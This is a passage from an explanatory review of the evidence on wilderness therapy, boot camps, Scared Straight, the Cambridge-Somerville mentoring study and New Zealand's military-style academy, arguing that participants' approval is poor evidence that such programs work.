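DeMille and colleagues wrote that random assignment was not possible, for ethical and practical reasons. It would be hard to tell the parents of a suicidal child that their child had been randomly assigned to no treatment. But a trial could compare two serious treatments, or use a waiting list when places are short. Long follow-up of a comparison group is also feasible. For *A longitudinal evaluation of prevalent negative beliefs about residential placement*, researchers interviewed teenagers from a Midwestern residential program and a comparison group every three months for four to eight years.

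### What remains when studies have controls

Enough controlled studies of young offenders and teenagers at risk of offending exist to average their results. In *The effectiveness of wilderness and adventure therapy programmes*, a review for Britain's Youth Endowment Fund, Mohan, Gaffney and colleagues (2025) found 46 effectiveness studies that met their requirement of a comparison group, nine of which had assigned participants at random. These young people differ from the clients of a $558-a-day program in Utah, so the results apply only loosely to programs of that kind.

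The table gives some of the main estimates as odds ratios, with numbers above 1 favoring the program. The interval shows the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If it includes 1, the results are compatible with no effect.

| Outcome | Studies | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Studies rated low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offending | 17 | 1.15 | 0.66–2.00 | 16 |
| Reoffending | 7 | 1.26 | 0.80–1.99 | 7 |
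| Aggression and other outward behavior problems | 11 | 1.69 | 0.63–4.53 | 10 |
| Mental health | 8 | 2.43 | 0.98–6.05 | 8 |
| Education | 13 | 1.77 | 1.08–2.92 | 13 |
| Social outcomes | 17 | 2.03 | 1.29–3.19 | 17 |
| Self-esteem | 15 | 2.05 | 1.41–2.97 | 15 |

Program participants did better than the comparison groups on self-esteem and social outcomes. An odds ratio of 2.05 corresponds to roughly 0.4 standard deviations, not far below the 0.49 for self-esteem in the 2016 meta-analysis. A fair share of the self-esteem improvement in that meta-analysis might therefore remain with a proper comparison group, at least among these young people. The interval for offending, the review's main outcome, runs from a substantial increase to a substantial reduction.

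Mohan and colleagues had low confidence in nearly every study and judged that the effects were unlikely to last. Their summary for general readers is more positive than the table. In it, they report "small positive impacts" on offending and a moderate positive effect on reoffending without mentioning that neither was statistically significant, so a program could mislead parents even by quoting the summary accurately.

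### Who does the research

Much of the research on private programs comes from people with ties to them. Aspen Education Group, a company that ran programs for troubled teenagers, paid for the nine-program study by Behrens and Satterfield. The next year, NATSAP (2007) listed Aspen as the corporate sponsor of the issue of its journal that carried a paper by the same two researchers. Two of the researchers on the RedCliff study worked for RedCliff. One of them, Steven DeMille, supervised the program's research and reminded parents to fill out the questionnaires, though neither employee analyzed the data. The Outdoor Behavioral Healthcare Council, an association of wilderness programs, paid for part of the study but had no influence on it, according to the paper.

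The field is small, and its researchers work alongside program staff. In 2011 Michael Gass of the University of New Hampshire, who co-wrote the RedCliff study, edited NATSAP's journal. Five of the 12 members of its editorial board held senior posts at programs. Behrens, Bettmann, Russell and Anita Tucker, who also co-wrote the RedCliff study, sat on the board too. That year's issue opened with an article headed "Participating NATSAP Programs Produce Results for Youth", although the study behind it had no comparison group.

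The numbers can still be accurate despite these ties. Few outsiders have access to the clients, so the data often has to come from affiliated researchers, who are often frank about limitations in their papers. The Washington review found the evidence too weak to use despite Russell's involvement. Readers usually can't check the judgment calls where affiliation matters most, such as whom to exclude, which questionnaire to rely on and whether to publish a disappointing result.

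ASTART, an advocacy group that warns parents about residential programs, objects in *Treatment Research Lacks Good Science* to the conflicts of interest in the Behrens studies and to industry websites that claim far more than the data show. ASTART has a side in the dispute too, but its second complaint is easy to verify. In its 2026 summary, NATSAP lists the reliance on parents' reports among the study's limitations but never mentions the lack of a comparison group, and it tells families that the data support these programs "as effective options".

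### Does forced transport change the result?

The studies most relevant to coercion test whether the way a teenager arrives at a program affects the outcome. In *The role of transport use in Adolescent wilderness treatment*, Tucker, Bettmann and colleagues (2015) studied 350 adolescents in one wilderness program, comparing those brought by a transport company with the others. Symptoms fell more among the transported teenagers, and the researchers concluded that transport had not harmed the outcome. They cautioned that the study covered only one program and had a limited design.

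In a second study, *Longitudinal Outcomes for Youth Transported to Wilderness Therapy Programs* (2018), Tucker, Combs and colleagues assessed clients at five points up to six months after discharge. Transported and non-transported clients improved at about the same rate. The researchers concluded that transport "does not appear to interfere with the treatment outcome" but called for more research on how clients perceive it.

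Average symptom scores in these studies count against the strong prediction that a teenager who arrives by force will be too angry or frightened to improve. They don't show that transport does no harm, though programs and parents can easily read them that way. Nevin Harper, Doug Magnuson and Will Dobud, who also study outdoor therapy, challenged the case for transport in a 2021 article, and there are good reasons to agree with them about what the studies can prove.

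The teenagers who came without a transport company were not necessarily volunteers. A 15-year-old whose parents drove them to the trailhead and left may have had no more choice than one brought by two transport staff. The studies compare two ways of arriving at a program that few minors are free to leave. They can't show how teenagers who chose treatment would have done, which is the comparison relevant to coercion.

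The two groups would also improve equally if the program had no effect on either. Regression to the mean and the passage of time affect transported teenagers as they do anyone else. Regression may even be larger in the transported group, because if parents hire transport when things are especially bad, those teenagers start further from their usual level. That could explain the larger drop in the 2015 study even if transport didn't help.

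Finally, questionnaires about general symptoms are poor at detecting the harm that critics describe. A teenager can become less depressed and still have nightmares about the men who took them from their bedroom, or never trust their parents again. To find out whether transport causes these harms, researchers have to ask about them directly and reach the people who stopped answering the program's emails.

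## Boot camp studies with a comparison group

Researchers have tested boot camps more rigorously than wilderness therapy or private boarding schools. Most boot camp participants are convicted offenders, so police and courts record their later arrests and convictions, and similar offenders sent to ordinary institutions can serve as a comparison group. On average, the camps have made almost no difference to reoffending, even though participants often come to think well of them.

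### The Campbell review

Wilson, MacKenzie and Mitchell (2005), in *Effects of Correctional Boot Camps on Offending*, pooled the research for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes reviews of social programs. They accepted a study only if it met four conditions:

- The program was residential, and had a military atmosphere or strenuous physical activity other than work.
- There was a comparison group on probation or in another facility, such as a jail.
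- All participants were under the supervision of the criminal or juvenile justice system.
- The researchers measured offending after the program, for example by arrests or convictions.

The second condition alone would have excluded most of the wilderness studies.

Wilson and colleagues found 152 documents that might qualify, obtained 144 of them and kept 43, which described 32 separate studies. Some studies covered several camps or states, so the 32 studies produced 43 samples, each with a boot camp group and a comparison group. The 43 samples included almost 120,000 adults and juveniles in total. Most of the studies were government reports and only eight had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, so disappointing results are less likely to have gone unreported.

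The average odds ratio for reoffending was 1.02, where numbers above 1 favor the boot camps. If 50 of every 100 people in the comparison groups reoffended, this ratio would mean that about 49.5 of every 100 boot camp participants did. Separate averages for arrests, convictions and returns to custody were also close to 1. The results at the earliest follow-up were close to 1 too, which is evidence against a real benefit that wears off.

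Results varied across studies by more than chance alone would produce. Some camps did better than the comparison group and others did worse, so the average effect could be near zero even if some camps help and others harm. Wilson and colleagues looked for what explained the difference and found little. Juvenile camps did slightly worse than adult camps, but the difference was not statistically significant.

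Four of the studies assigned people at random, and their average result was slightly unfavorable to the camps. Three of the four left boot camp dropouts out of the analysis. This serious flaw should have made the camps look better, but the camps still showed no benefit.

Counseling was the only program feature appreciably linked to the results. Juvenile camps without counseling had higher reoffending than their comparison groups, and the difference between camps with and without it was statistically significant. But only three juvenile camps lacked counseling, and the difference shrank after adjustment for study methods. Across all ages, camps that emphasized treatment had an average ratio of 1.10, against 0.90 for those that emphasized drill and discipline. If half of the comparison group reoffended, that would be about 48 reoffenders per 100 participants in treatment-focused camps and 53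 in drill-focused camps. A gap of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). Counseling may help while drill adds nothing, but these studies can't establish that.

The review disclosed that MacKenzie had argued in earlier publications that boot camps without treatment and aftercare don't work. Wilson and colleagues still reached a fairly mild conclusion, that the camps are neither as good as advocates expect nor as bad as critics think.

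### No difference from what?

Most of the comparison groups were in jail, prison or a juvenile institution, so an odds ratio of 1.02 means that boot camps did about as well as other kinds of confinement. It doesn't show how the same people would have done at home, which is what a parent considering a private camp needs to know. In the three studies that compared boot camps with probation, the boot camps did considerably worse. Wilson and colleagues advised against giving this result much weight because there were so few studies, but it offers little reassurance to anyone considering sending a teenager to a camp instead of leaving them in the community.

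Even if boot camp participants reoffend at the same rate as comparison groups, a government may still have reason to run the camps. A typical camp lasts three to six months, so if it replaces a longer sentence, the offender spends less time confined and the state saves money. Meade and Steiner (2010), in *The total effects of boot camps that house juveniles*, found that camps appeared to reduce the number of beds that other institutions needed. The saving disappears if judges use the camps for teenagers who would otherwise have received probation, because more young people end up confined.

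### Results for juveniles

Meade and Steiner reviewed only camps that took people under 18. These camps were already in decline when the review was done. State juvenile agencies ran 30 in 1995, but by the fall of 2009 only 11 states still had any.

Of 23 evaluations of boot camps for juvenile offenders, 14 found no difference in reoffending, four found more and five found less. Two of the five favorable evaluations had no comparison group, which leaves three. Seven of the 14 that found no difference came from small Florida camps with fewer than 65 teenagers in each group, too few to reliably detect a moderate benefit.

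Five randomized trials, most of them larger, are more informative:

| Location | Boot camp group | Comparison group | Follow-up | Result for boot camp group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile County, Alabama | 187 | 187 | 28 months | No difference in reconviction |
| Colorado | 124 | 116 | 28 months | No difference in reconviction |
| Cuyahoga County, Ohio | 170 | 172 | 21–24 months | More new convictions |
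| Indiana | 107 | 98 | 4–6 months | No difference in returns to custody |
| California | 344 | 277 | 2–9 years | No difference in rearrest |

None of the five studies found a reduction. Meade and Steiner gave all of them the top grade for method, but the grade reflects random assignment and doesn't account for problems such as excluding dropouts.

Their review doesn't settle the question of counseling either. The camps offered treatment in four of the five favorable evaluations and only one of the four unfavorable ones, but also in 12 of the 14 that found no difference.

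Three studies of one camp in Los Angeles County reached different conclusions depending on the comparison group. In the study without one, self-reported delinquency fell significantly among 137 participants. The second study compared 100 participants with 100 other youths, adjusting for differences between them, and found that the participants reported significantly more delinquency. The third matched 427 participants with 427 others and found no difference in their official records over five years.

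### Better attitudes, same reoffending

Participants' attitudes improved much more consistently than their behavior did. Meade and Steiner found seven studies of attitudes and adjustment during a stay at a juvenile camp, and five reported several improvements, such as less depression or higher self-esteem. All ten studies of camps that mixed juveniles with adults reported at least one improvement, and none reported a decline. Nine of these 17 studies had no comparison group, so some of the change may be regression to the mean.

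Weak studies alone don't explain the improvement. The largest study compared boys and girls in 27 juvenile boot camps with others in traditional facilities. Those in the boot camps felt better prepared for release and less threatened by other residents, but more threatened by staff.

These better attitudes didn't reliably lead to less crime. Researchers measured both at camps in five states, mostly among people in their late teens and early twenties. Antisocial attitudes declined significantly in all five. Reoffending was no different from the comparison group's in Georgia, South Carolina and Texas, and lower in Louisiana. In New York, the only difference was that fewer participants returned to custody for breaking the rules of their release.

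In two places the participants approved of the camp and then did worse than the comparison group:

- At a camp run by a Texas school district, 23 participants aged 10 to 16 came to see the program as more beneficial during their stay, but they became less confident that it would keep them out of trouble. In a larger group from the same program, rearrests were significantly more common than among juveniles on probation.
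- In Oklahoma, most of the 83 participants surveyed believed that boot camp had rehabilitated them. Among 560 participants there, reconvictions over 30 months were significantly more common than among 802 people released from ordinary confinement.

The Oklahoma comparison is weak because the researchers didn't establish that the two groups were initially alike. Both surveys also took place around the time of the stay, so they didn't measure what participants thought later, once some were back in court. Still, a testimonial collected at a boot camp graduation, with the family in the audience, would probably have been positive in either place.

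### New Zealand's military-style academy

New Zealand recently had the same argument about a much smaller program. In July 2024 its children's ministry, Oranga Tamariki, opened a pilot "military-style academy," which the press calls a boot camp, for ten persistent young offenders. According to Oranga Tamariki's *Final evaluation report Military-Style Academy Pilot* (2025), written by an outside firm, all the participants were Māori boys and most were 17. They had committed an average of nearly nine offenses each in the six months before custody.

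The boys spent 12 weeks in a separate wing of a youth justice residence in Palmerston North, with uniforms, drill, exercise, schooling and group therapy. They then had nine months of support in the community, at first with a mentor for 30 hours a week. Courts had already sentenced all of them to custody, and they could choose to serve the sentence in the academy or an ordinary residence. Some chose the academy because they hoped to get home sooner, others because they were promised help for their families as part of the pilot.

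One boy left within two weeks and the ministry replaced him, so 11 took part. Another died in a car crash soon after the residential phase. A third boy left near the end because he had entered the adult court process. The remaining eight completed the year.

When the pilot closed, Karen Chhour, the minister for children, called the feedback "overwhelmingly positive", according to Inside Government's *Military academy pilot concludes in Palmerston North*. The interviews in the evaluation are more mixed. The boys liked the Māori cultural activities, the trips and the physical training, but often called the therapy a waste of time. One who had gone back into custody said, "I tried to stay out, but it didn't last very long", and another promised not to go back again.

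Families saw more maturity and openness, and some boys got on better with their parents. "As for the bootcamp, I have to say it was a success," one parent said in Oranga Tamariki's *Military-Style Academy Pilot Final Evaluation Report Topline Findings* (2025), but added that "my son needed more help". Staff were proud of the residential phase, which had no physical fights in its 12 weeks, while fights were regular in other youth justice residences. Most of the staff and others interviewed did not credit the military elements with much of the boys' progress, although some valued the routine.

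### How many reoffended

Published counts of the boys who reoffended differ. RNZ's *Implementation of boot camp rushed, report concludes* (2025) gives seven of ten, and also reports Chhour's statement that two of nine had not reoffended. *Second young offender bootcamp pilot to begin as proposed law delayed* (Pearse, 2026) gives six of ten. The evaluation omits the overall figure to protect the boys' privacy, but shows that five of nine had reoffended within two months.

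The sources disagree mostly about the denominator. Ten boys finished the residential phase, but the ministry's analysts left out the one who died and counted nine. The ministry told RNZ that seven had reoffended seriously enough to go back into custody for a time, which fits the minister's statement that two had not. The best figure is therefore seven of nine, or 78 percent. Five of the seven reoffended in the first two months. Pearse's figure of six may be an earlier count. None of the figures includes the boy who left in the first weeks.

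Offending here means that the police took formal action, such as a warning or a prosecution. Courts had not always confirmed the offenses.

### The government's case and the matched group

The government argues that simply counting reoffenders is the wrong test for boys with such long records, and that less frequent and less serious offending is already a success. That standard is reasonable. Some of these boys had rarely lasted more than a week or so outside custody, and a boy who goes from robbery to shoplifting does considerably less harm to others.

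The before-and-after figures look good by this standard. The nine boys committed 78 offenses in the six months before custody and 59 in the six months after release. Violent offenses, including robbery, fell by two-thirds, but burglaries rose from six to 13.

The ministry also compared the nine with other young people who had received the same kind of sentence but had not attended the academy. Its analysts started with 51 of these young people and picked the nine whose earlier offending was most similar.

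| Outcome | Academy (9) | Matched group (9) | All others (51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within six weeks (smoothed) | 20% | 67% | 49% |
| Offended less often | 67% | 78% | 75% |
| Lower total seriousness | 67% | 67% | 69% |
| Less serious worst offense | 67% | 22% | 49% |

The academy boys took longer to reoffend, and more of them avoided committing another offense as serious as their worst earlier one. But the matched group was slightly more likely to reduce how often they offended, and did equally well on the total seriousness of their offenses. The drop from 78 offenses to 59 is poor evidence that the academy worked, since most boys with similar records also offended less without it.

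The ministry's summary emphasizes that five of the nine academy boys (56 percent, though the summary prints 59) improved on all three measures of frequency and seriousness, compared with two of the nine in the matched group. It omits that the matched group did as well or better on two of the three measures.

Even the most favorable of the three results could be due to chance. Six academy boys and two matched boys had a less serious worst offense than before. If the academy made no difference and those eight boys were divided at random between two groups of nine, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur about 15 percent of the time. Researchers usually look for a probability below 5 percent. If one academy boy had committed one additional serious robbery and one matched boy had committed one fewer, the split could have been five to three.

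Time in custody complicates the comparison further. Most of the boys went back into custody during the follow-up, where they had little opportunity to steal cars, and the analysis describes no adjustment for this. The slower return to crime may be real, but each boy had a mentor for 30 hours a week at the time, and mentoring could have the same effect without a boot camp.

The evaluators concluded that the pilot had contributed to "meaningful and positive change", but warned that firmer conclusions would need more participants and a longer follow-up. The warning is better supported than the conclusion, because nine boys are too few to show whether the academy worked.

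### From volunteers to court orders

The ministry started a second academy in March 2026, again with young people who had agreed to take part, according to Oranga Tamariki's *Next steps on Military-Style Academy Programmes* (2026). In early September, the opposition Labour Party called for an end to the program after two alleged assaults. The party also objected to plans to restrict participants' ability to leave, according to Tukaki's *Boot Camp Backlash* (2026).

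Parliament passed the law anyway that month, and it received royal assent on September 24, according to New Zealand Parliament's *Oranga Tamariki (Responding to Serious Youth Offending) Amendment Bill* (2026). The law lets the Youth Court declare someone a "young serious offender" and creates a military-style academy order. In the New Zealand Government's *Bill continues progress on responding to serious youth offending* (2026), Chhour called the order the most intensive response available to the court and said it combines discipline with education, therapy and planning for release.

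Chhour also pointed to a 26 percent fall in the number of serious youth offenders since June 2023 as proof that "targeted, decisive action" works. That fall is little evidence of the academy's effect, because the academy opened a year into that period and took ten boys. The Children's Commissioner opposed the bill, and the commissioner's office, Mana Mokopuna (2026), warned that it risked exposing children to further harm. The office objected, among other things, to raising the maximum length of custody orders from six to 18 months.

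The pilot is even weaker evidence for the new law than for the academy. The evaluators thought choosing to take part had made the boys more motivated. A court order removes that choice, so boys ordered to attend could have worse results even if the pilot did help.

### The strongest favorable trial

The best evidence for a military-style program also comes from volunteers. The National Guard, the part-time military force of the American states, runs Youth ChalleNGe for 16- to 18-year-olds who have dropped out of high school. Participants live in barracks for about five months, where they wear uniforms, drill, do physical training and follow strict rules, but also take classes and prepare for jobs. They then receive a year of mentoring.

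In 2005 and 2006, ten of the programs had more qualified applicants than places and used a lottery to decide whom to admit. About 3,000 young people entered the study. Millenky, Bloom and colleagues (2011), in *Staying on Course*, reported the results of a survey of about 1,200 of them three years later:

| Outcome after three years | Admitted by lottery | Not admitted |
|---|---|---|
| High school diploma or equivalent (GED) | 72% | 56% |
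| Some college credit | 35% | 19% |
| Employed | 58% | 51% |

Those admitted also earned about 20 percent more per year. The analysis was by intention to treat, so it included applicants who won a place but dropped out or never showed up. The odds ratio for earning a diploma was about 2.0, far from the boot camps' 1.02 for reoffending. Part of the gain in diplomas is unsurprising because the program prepares people for the GED exam, but the higher earnings are harder to explain by that preparation. The program had little lasting effect on crime or health.

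Even in ChalleNGe, most of the successes would have happened anyway. Of every 100 people admitted, 72 had a diploma or GED three years later and could sincerely credit the program, but about 56 would have had one without it.

Youth ChalleNGe shows that a program with military discipline can help, but not whether the discipline itself helped, because those admitted also got the classes, the mentor and five months away from home.

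The study also does not test coercion. Everyone in it, including the comparison group, had applied, and participants could quit. The program turned away people in serious trouble with the law, who are the usual population of correctional boot camps. The lottery therefore measured the effect of getting a place on teenagers who wanted one. Teenagers whose parents or a judge send them to a camp against their will may respond quite differently to the same drill and classes, and the trial does not show how.

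## When participants approve and measured outcomes disagree

Juvenile boot camps often improved attitudes without reducing reoffending, but researchers surveyed participants around the time of their stay, while people usually give testimonials of later approval years afterward. The best test of such testimony is the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which randomly assigned boys to a program in the 1930s and asked them about it some thirty years after it ended. Most of the men who answered thought it had helped them, but according to their records, the boys in the program had done worse than similar boys who were not.

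The program was friendly and not coercive. The boys lived at home, and their counselors took them on trips and helped with schoolwork. The study tests whether people can tell from their own lives that a program worked, but it can't show how force affects teenagers.

### The Cambridge-Somerville experiment

Richard Clarke Cabot, a Harvard physician, started the study in 1935. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022) recount in *Cohort Profile* that Cabot was appalled that 80 percent of the men in a study of a Massachusetts reformatory had reoffended, and insisted that the new program not be punitive. His idea, which he called "directed friendship", resembled what is now called mentoring.

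Schools, welfare agencies, churches and the police referred boys aged 5 to 13 from working-class areas of Cambridge and Somerville, Massachusetts. About half were considered difficult and half average. Psychologists rated each boy on 142 characteristics, such as health, aggressiveness and discipline at home, and paired the boys who were most alike. A coin toss then decided which boy in each of the 325 pairs would get a counselor. When wartime shortages forced the organizers to shrink the program in 1942, they dropped whole pairs, which left 253.

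Counselors visited each boy about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program* (McCord, 1981) reports that more than half of the boys received tutoring, over 100 received medical or psychiatric attention, and almost half went to summer camps. The control group received no special services. The program ended in 1945.

The first two follow-ups found no effect on crime. By 1948, 96 treated boys and 92 controls had appeared in court. By 1956, 107 treated men and 95 controls had convictions for serious crimes.

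Joan McCord, a criminologist who had worked on the 1956 follow-up, began a third follow-up in 1975. Her son said in the Freakonomics Radio episode *When Helping Hurts* that she was convinced computer analysis would reveal benefits earlier analyses had missed. Her team searched telephone books and state records and had located 98 percent of the men by 1979.

McCord counted an outcome as undesirable if a man had been convicted of a serious crime, had died before 35, or had been diagnosed with alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression. Forty-two percent of the treated men had an undesirable outcome, compared with 32 percent of the controls. McCord later said the result was so surprising that she "began from scratch a second time".

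### What the men said

Yet the men remembered the program warmly. Richard Parente, a research assistant who interviewed many of them, told Freakonomics Radio that some volunteered remarks such as "I would've gone to prison". Others told the team that the mentoring was among the best things that had happened to them.

In her first report, published in *American Psychologist* in 1978, McCord described asking 208 of the treated men by mail in what ways, if any, the project had been helpful. She received 113 replies (54 percent), and two-thirds of those men, about 76, said that it had helped. Depending on what the other 95 thought, the share of all 208 who believed it had helped could be from 37 to 82 percent. The men who had died young, whose deaths counted as undesirable outcomes, could not answer.

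So nobody knows what share of the whole treatment group approved. But about 76 men said the program had helped them, though it had no measurable benefit for the group. In *Crime in Moral and Social Contexts* (1990), her presidential address to the American Society of Criminology, McCord concluded that neither the people who gave the treatment nor those who received it were good judges of its effects.

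A man who learned to read with his counselor's help could fairly call the program helpful even if it did nothing about his drinking. Some of the men probably meant only this kind of help, and their testimony is true. But a man who says the program kept him out of prison is making a claim about crime, and by 1956 the treated men were no less likely than the controls to have been convicted of a serious crime.

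### Why no participant could see the harm

Of every 100 treated men, 58 had avoided every outcome on McCord's list by middle age. Judging by the control group, 68 would have done so without the program. Each man knows how his life went, but none of them knows whether he would have avoided those outcomes without the program.

The 58 who did well can all credit the program. They had a counselor for years and their lives turned out all right, which is what they would expect if the counselor had helped. Some may even be correct. The figures of 42 and 32 percent establish only the net effect, which could be ten men harmed and nobody helped, or a larger number harmed and some helped. The columns of this table show three possibilities that fit the figures equally well:

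| What the program did for each of 100 men | Nobody helped | Ten helped | As many helped as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did well, and would have anyway | 58 | 48 | 26 |
| Did well because of the program | 0 | 10 | 32 |
| Did badly because of the program | 10 | 20 | 42 |
| Did badly, and would have anyway | 32 | 22 | 0 |

In the first column, every man who says the program kept him out of prison is wrong. In the third, most of the men who did well did so because of the program, yet it did more harm than good. The third column is far-fetched, but no survey of the men could rule it out, because in all three columns the same 58 men have good lives and the same 42 do not.

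The men who were worse off because of the program were in no better position to notice. Suppose one of them is 45, drinks heavily and has a conviction for burglary. He grew up poor, perhaps without a father at home, and remembers a kind counselor who took him to ball games. He has many likelier explanations for his troubles than the counselor. Even if he suspected the program, he could not show that he was one of the ten extra men rather than one of the 32 who would have done badly anyway.

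Participants can recognize some kinds of harm themselves. If a staff member breaks a teenager's arm, the teenager knows what happened and who did it. But when a program raises the risk of a common problem from 32 to 42 percent, only a comparison of groups can reveal the increase. Benefits of this kind also show up only in a comparison. If one of the 42 percent had blamed his counselor for his drinking, his account alone would have been no better evidence of the program's effect than the others' gratitude.

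### How far the harm finding survives

The study has become a standard example of an *iatrogenic effect*, meaning harm caused by an intervention meant to help, though the evidence for the harm is weaker than that reputation suggests.

The two groups were not perfectly matched. The organizers assigned eight boys without a coin toss because they joined late, and put brothers in the same group, which affected 40 boys. Comparisons found no statistically significant differences at the start, but the criminologist Denise Gottfredson noticed that small differences favored the controls on 19 of 20 variables. Fathers were absent from the homes of 31 percent of the treated boys and 23 percent of the controls, though more of the controls had unemployed fathers. Such differences could explain some of the later gap.

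Chance could also account for some of the difference. With 253 men in each group, a gap of 10 percentage points has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the true difference might be as small as 2 points or as large as 18. McCord also compared the groups on many outcomes, which makes it more likely that some differences would look significant by chance.

One of the best-known results is that treated men were more likely to commit two or more crimes, but this applies only to men who had committed at least one. The coin toss made the full groups comparable, but not the offenders within them. If the program led some boys to commit a first crime, or stopped others from committing one, the offenders in the two groups would be different kinds of people.

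Welsh and colleagues also point out that McCord's 1978 analysis, for unknown reasons, ignored the matched pairs when records for 26 men were missing. In 1981 she used the pairs, dropped the 12 pairs in which one man was missing, and still found harm, which answers much of the objection. Zimmerman, Welsh and Zane later announced a reanalysis of the men's offending up to middle age, using several measures, but their conference abstract contains no results.

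Popular accounts have overstated the finding. On the radio program, McCord's son said that the treated men did significantly worse on all seven measures, including satisfaction with their marriages. The list published by Northeastern University, which now runs the study, includes alcoholism, mental illness, early death, stress-related illness and unsatisfying work, but not marriage. The university reports that the treated men did not do better on any outcome.

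### The mortality follow-up

The most important retest came in 2019, when nearly all of the men had died. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, traced 488 of the 506 men and compared deaths within 235 complete pairs. They found no statistically significant difference in how many had died, how early, or from what causes:

| Outcome | Treated | Controls | Relative risk in matched pairs (95% interval) |
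|---|---|---|---|
| Died before 40 | 18 | 14 | 1.15 (0.55–2.43) |
| Died of unnatural causes | 25 | 18 | 1.19 (0.65–2.18) |
| Died by the end of 2017 | 231 | 215 | 1.05 (0.99–1.11) |

A relative risk above 1 means more deaths among the treated men. The counts include all 253 men in each group, but the relative risks include only the complete pairs.

The researchers concluded that the harm to survival seen in middle age did not persist. They wrote that the early-death finding "may have been a singular event", whatever the program's effects on other outcomes. The criminologists David Farrington and David Hawkins suggested in a commentary that the original effect was probably rather weak.

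This does not fully refute McCord, who counted deaths before age 35, whereas the new study's youngest cutoff was 40. Every estimate in the table is also slightly unfavorable to the program. In an analysis of the timing of deaths, the treated men's death rate was 18 percent higher, with an interval from 2 percent lower to 41 percent higher. A modest effect on survival is still possible, but there is no good evidence for one.

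The follow-up also did not cover crime, alcoholism or mental illness, which made up most of McCord's undesirable outcomes. Her percentages, applied to 253 men in each group, imply about 25 more undesirable outcomes among the treated men. Only 32 men in the study died before 40, split fairly evenly between the groups, so early deaths probably explain little of that gap.

Welsh (2025), in *The Longitudinal‐Experimental Design and the Development and Prevention of Criminal Offending*, still reports harm in middle age and favors McCord's explanation from the 1990s, that the boys who went to summer camp may have picked up bad habits from one another. Those boys accounted for much of the harm, but counselors chose who went and may have sent boys who were already heading for trouble. McCord had earlier proposed that the program raised the boys' hopes and then left them disappointed. If the summer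 camp explanation is right, residential programs could do similar harm, because they put troubled teenagers together for months.

The program plausibly did modest harm, but this is unconfirmed. Its lack of benefit is much better established, since no follow-up in seventy years has found that it reduced crime or lengthened lives. Even if the program did no harm, the testimonials conflict with these findings, because two-thirds of the men who answered said it had helped them.

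People in the field found this hard to accept. McCord received hostile phone calls, and people yelled at her in public about her work, according to Northeastern University's *This researcher faced pushback* (2026).

### Scared Straight

Scared Straight programs take teenagers into a prison for a few hours, where inmates try to frighten them away from crime. The best-known one ran at Rahway State Prison in New Jersey, where men serving long sentences shouted at visiting teenagers and described rape and murder behind bars. The 1978 documentary *Scared Straight!* followed 17 of these visitors and reported that 16 had stayed out of trouble for three months. It claimed success rates of 80 to 90 percent for the program overall. The film won an Academy Award, and many other states started similar programs.

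James Finckenauer, a criminologist at Rutgers University, tested the Rahway program by assigning 81 juveniles to visit the prison or not. Over the next six months, 41 percent of the visitors committed new offenses, compared with 11 percent of the others. Staff did not always follow the random assignment, so the size of the difference is doubtful. But 89 percent of the teenagers who never went to Rahway stayed out of trouble, which is within the film's success rate of 80 to 90 percent. That rate is impressive only if most of the teenagers would otherwise have been arrested within months.

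*"Scared Straight" and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) reviews nine randomized trials of prison-visit programs, with 946 participants in total. Seven of the trials had usable figures on reoffending. Their combined odds ratio was 1.68 (confidence interval 1.20 to 2.36), where a number above 1 means more offending among those who visited the prison. At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 teenagers in the control groups offended, about 63 of every 100 visitors would. This is stronger evidence of harm than the Cambridge-Somerville study provides, because it comes from several experiments and the interval excludes 1.

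One of the nine trials, at the Menard prison in Illinois, included surveys of the teenagers, their parents and their teachers, which found unanimous support for the visits. But 17 percent of the teenagers who visited the prison had new contact with the police, compared with 12 percent of those who did not visit. With only 161 teenagers in the trial, that difference could easily be due to chance, but the results showed no sign of the benefit that everyone surveyed believed in.

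Parents and teachers had more evidence than the teenagers did, because they could watch a boy for weeks after the visit and notice that he seemed shaken or polite. But they could not know how he would have behaved if he had stayed home that day.

### Satisfaction with children's mental health care

The largest study of satisfaction and outcomes in children's services took place at Fort Bragg, an army post in North Carolina. In the early 1990s the U.S. Army spent about $80 million there on a coordinated mental health system for the children of military families. The system added case managers, home treatment and day programs to the usual choice of weekly therapy or a hospital. The psychologist Leonard Bickman and colleagues followed nearly 1,000 families, some at Fort Bragg and others at two army posts with ordinary care.

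Bickman (1996), in *A Continuum of Care*, reported that Fort Bragg families got treatment more easily and were more satisfied with it, but their children's symptoms improved no more than those of children at the other two posts. The new system also cost considerably more. The army had not assigned families at random, so the groups may have differed in ways that hid a benefit. Children at all three posts got better on average, so parents at Fort Bragg had a real improvement to be satisfied with.

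Parents had good reason to be more satisfied. Shorter waits and helpful staff are worth having, and parents are good judges of both. But their approval is not a sign that the treatment was more effective.

The Fort Bragg study compared whole groups of families. Lambert, Salzer and Bickman (1998) tested whether more satisfied families had children who improved more, in *Clinical outcome, consumer satisfaction, and ad hoc ratings of improvement in children's mental health*. They checked satisfaction scores against the change in symptoms between repeated measurements and found little or no relationship. Satisfaction scores alone would therefore not have shown a program which clients had improved, let alone which had improved because of treatment. Among Teen Challenge graduates, too, satisfaction had little to do with staying sober.

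### Where satisfaction does follow outcomes

In general medicine, patients' opinions often agree with other measures of quality. Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013) reviewed 55 studies in *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience and clinical safety and effectiveness*. They found that patients with better experiences generally received safer and more effective care, both in hospitals and in doctors' offices. This makes sense because patients notice whether a nurse answers the call button or anyone explains how to take a new drug, and these things affect recovery.

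One exception is *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012), which analyzed a national survey of about 52,000 American adults. After adjusting for differences in health, it found that the most satisfied patients were 26 percent more likely to die during follow-up than the least satisfied. The adjustment may have missed some illness, so the study doesn't show that satisfaction is dangerous. Most studies in the more favorable review have the same weakness, because healthier patients may be both easier to please and easier to treat.

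Satisfaction is most useful as evidence when people can observe what matters and have something to compare it with. Someone with long-standing migraines who takes a pill ten times and feels better within an hour each time has good reason to say the pill works. But a teenager goes through a wilderness program or boarding school once, over months when much else is changing, and the results parents care about most take years to appear.

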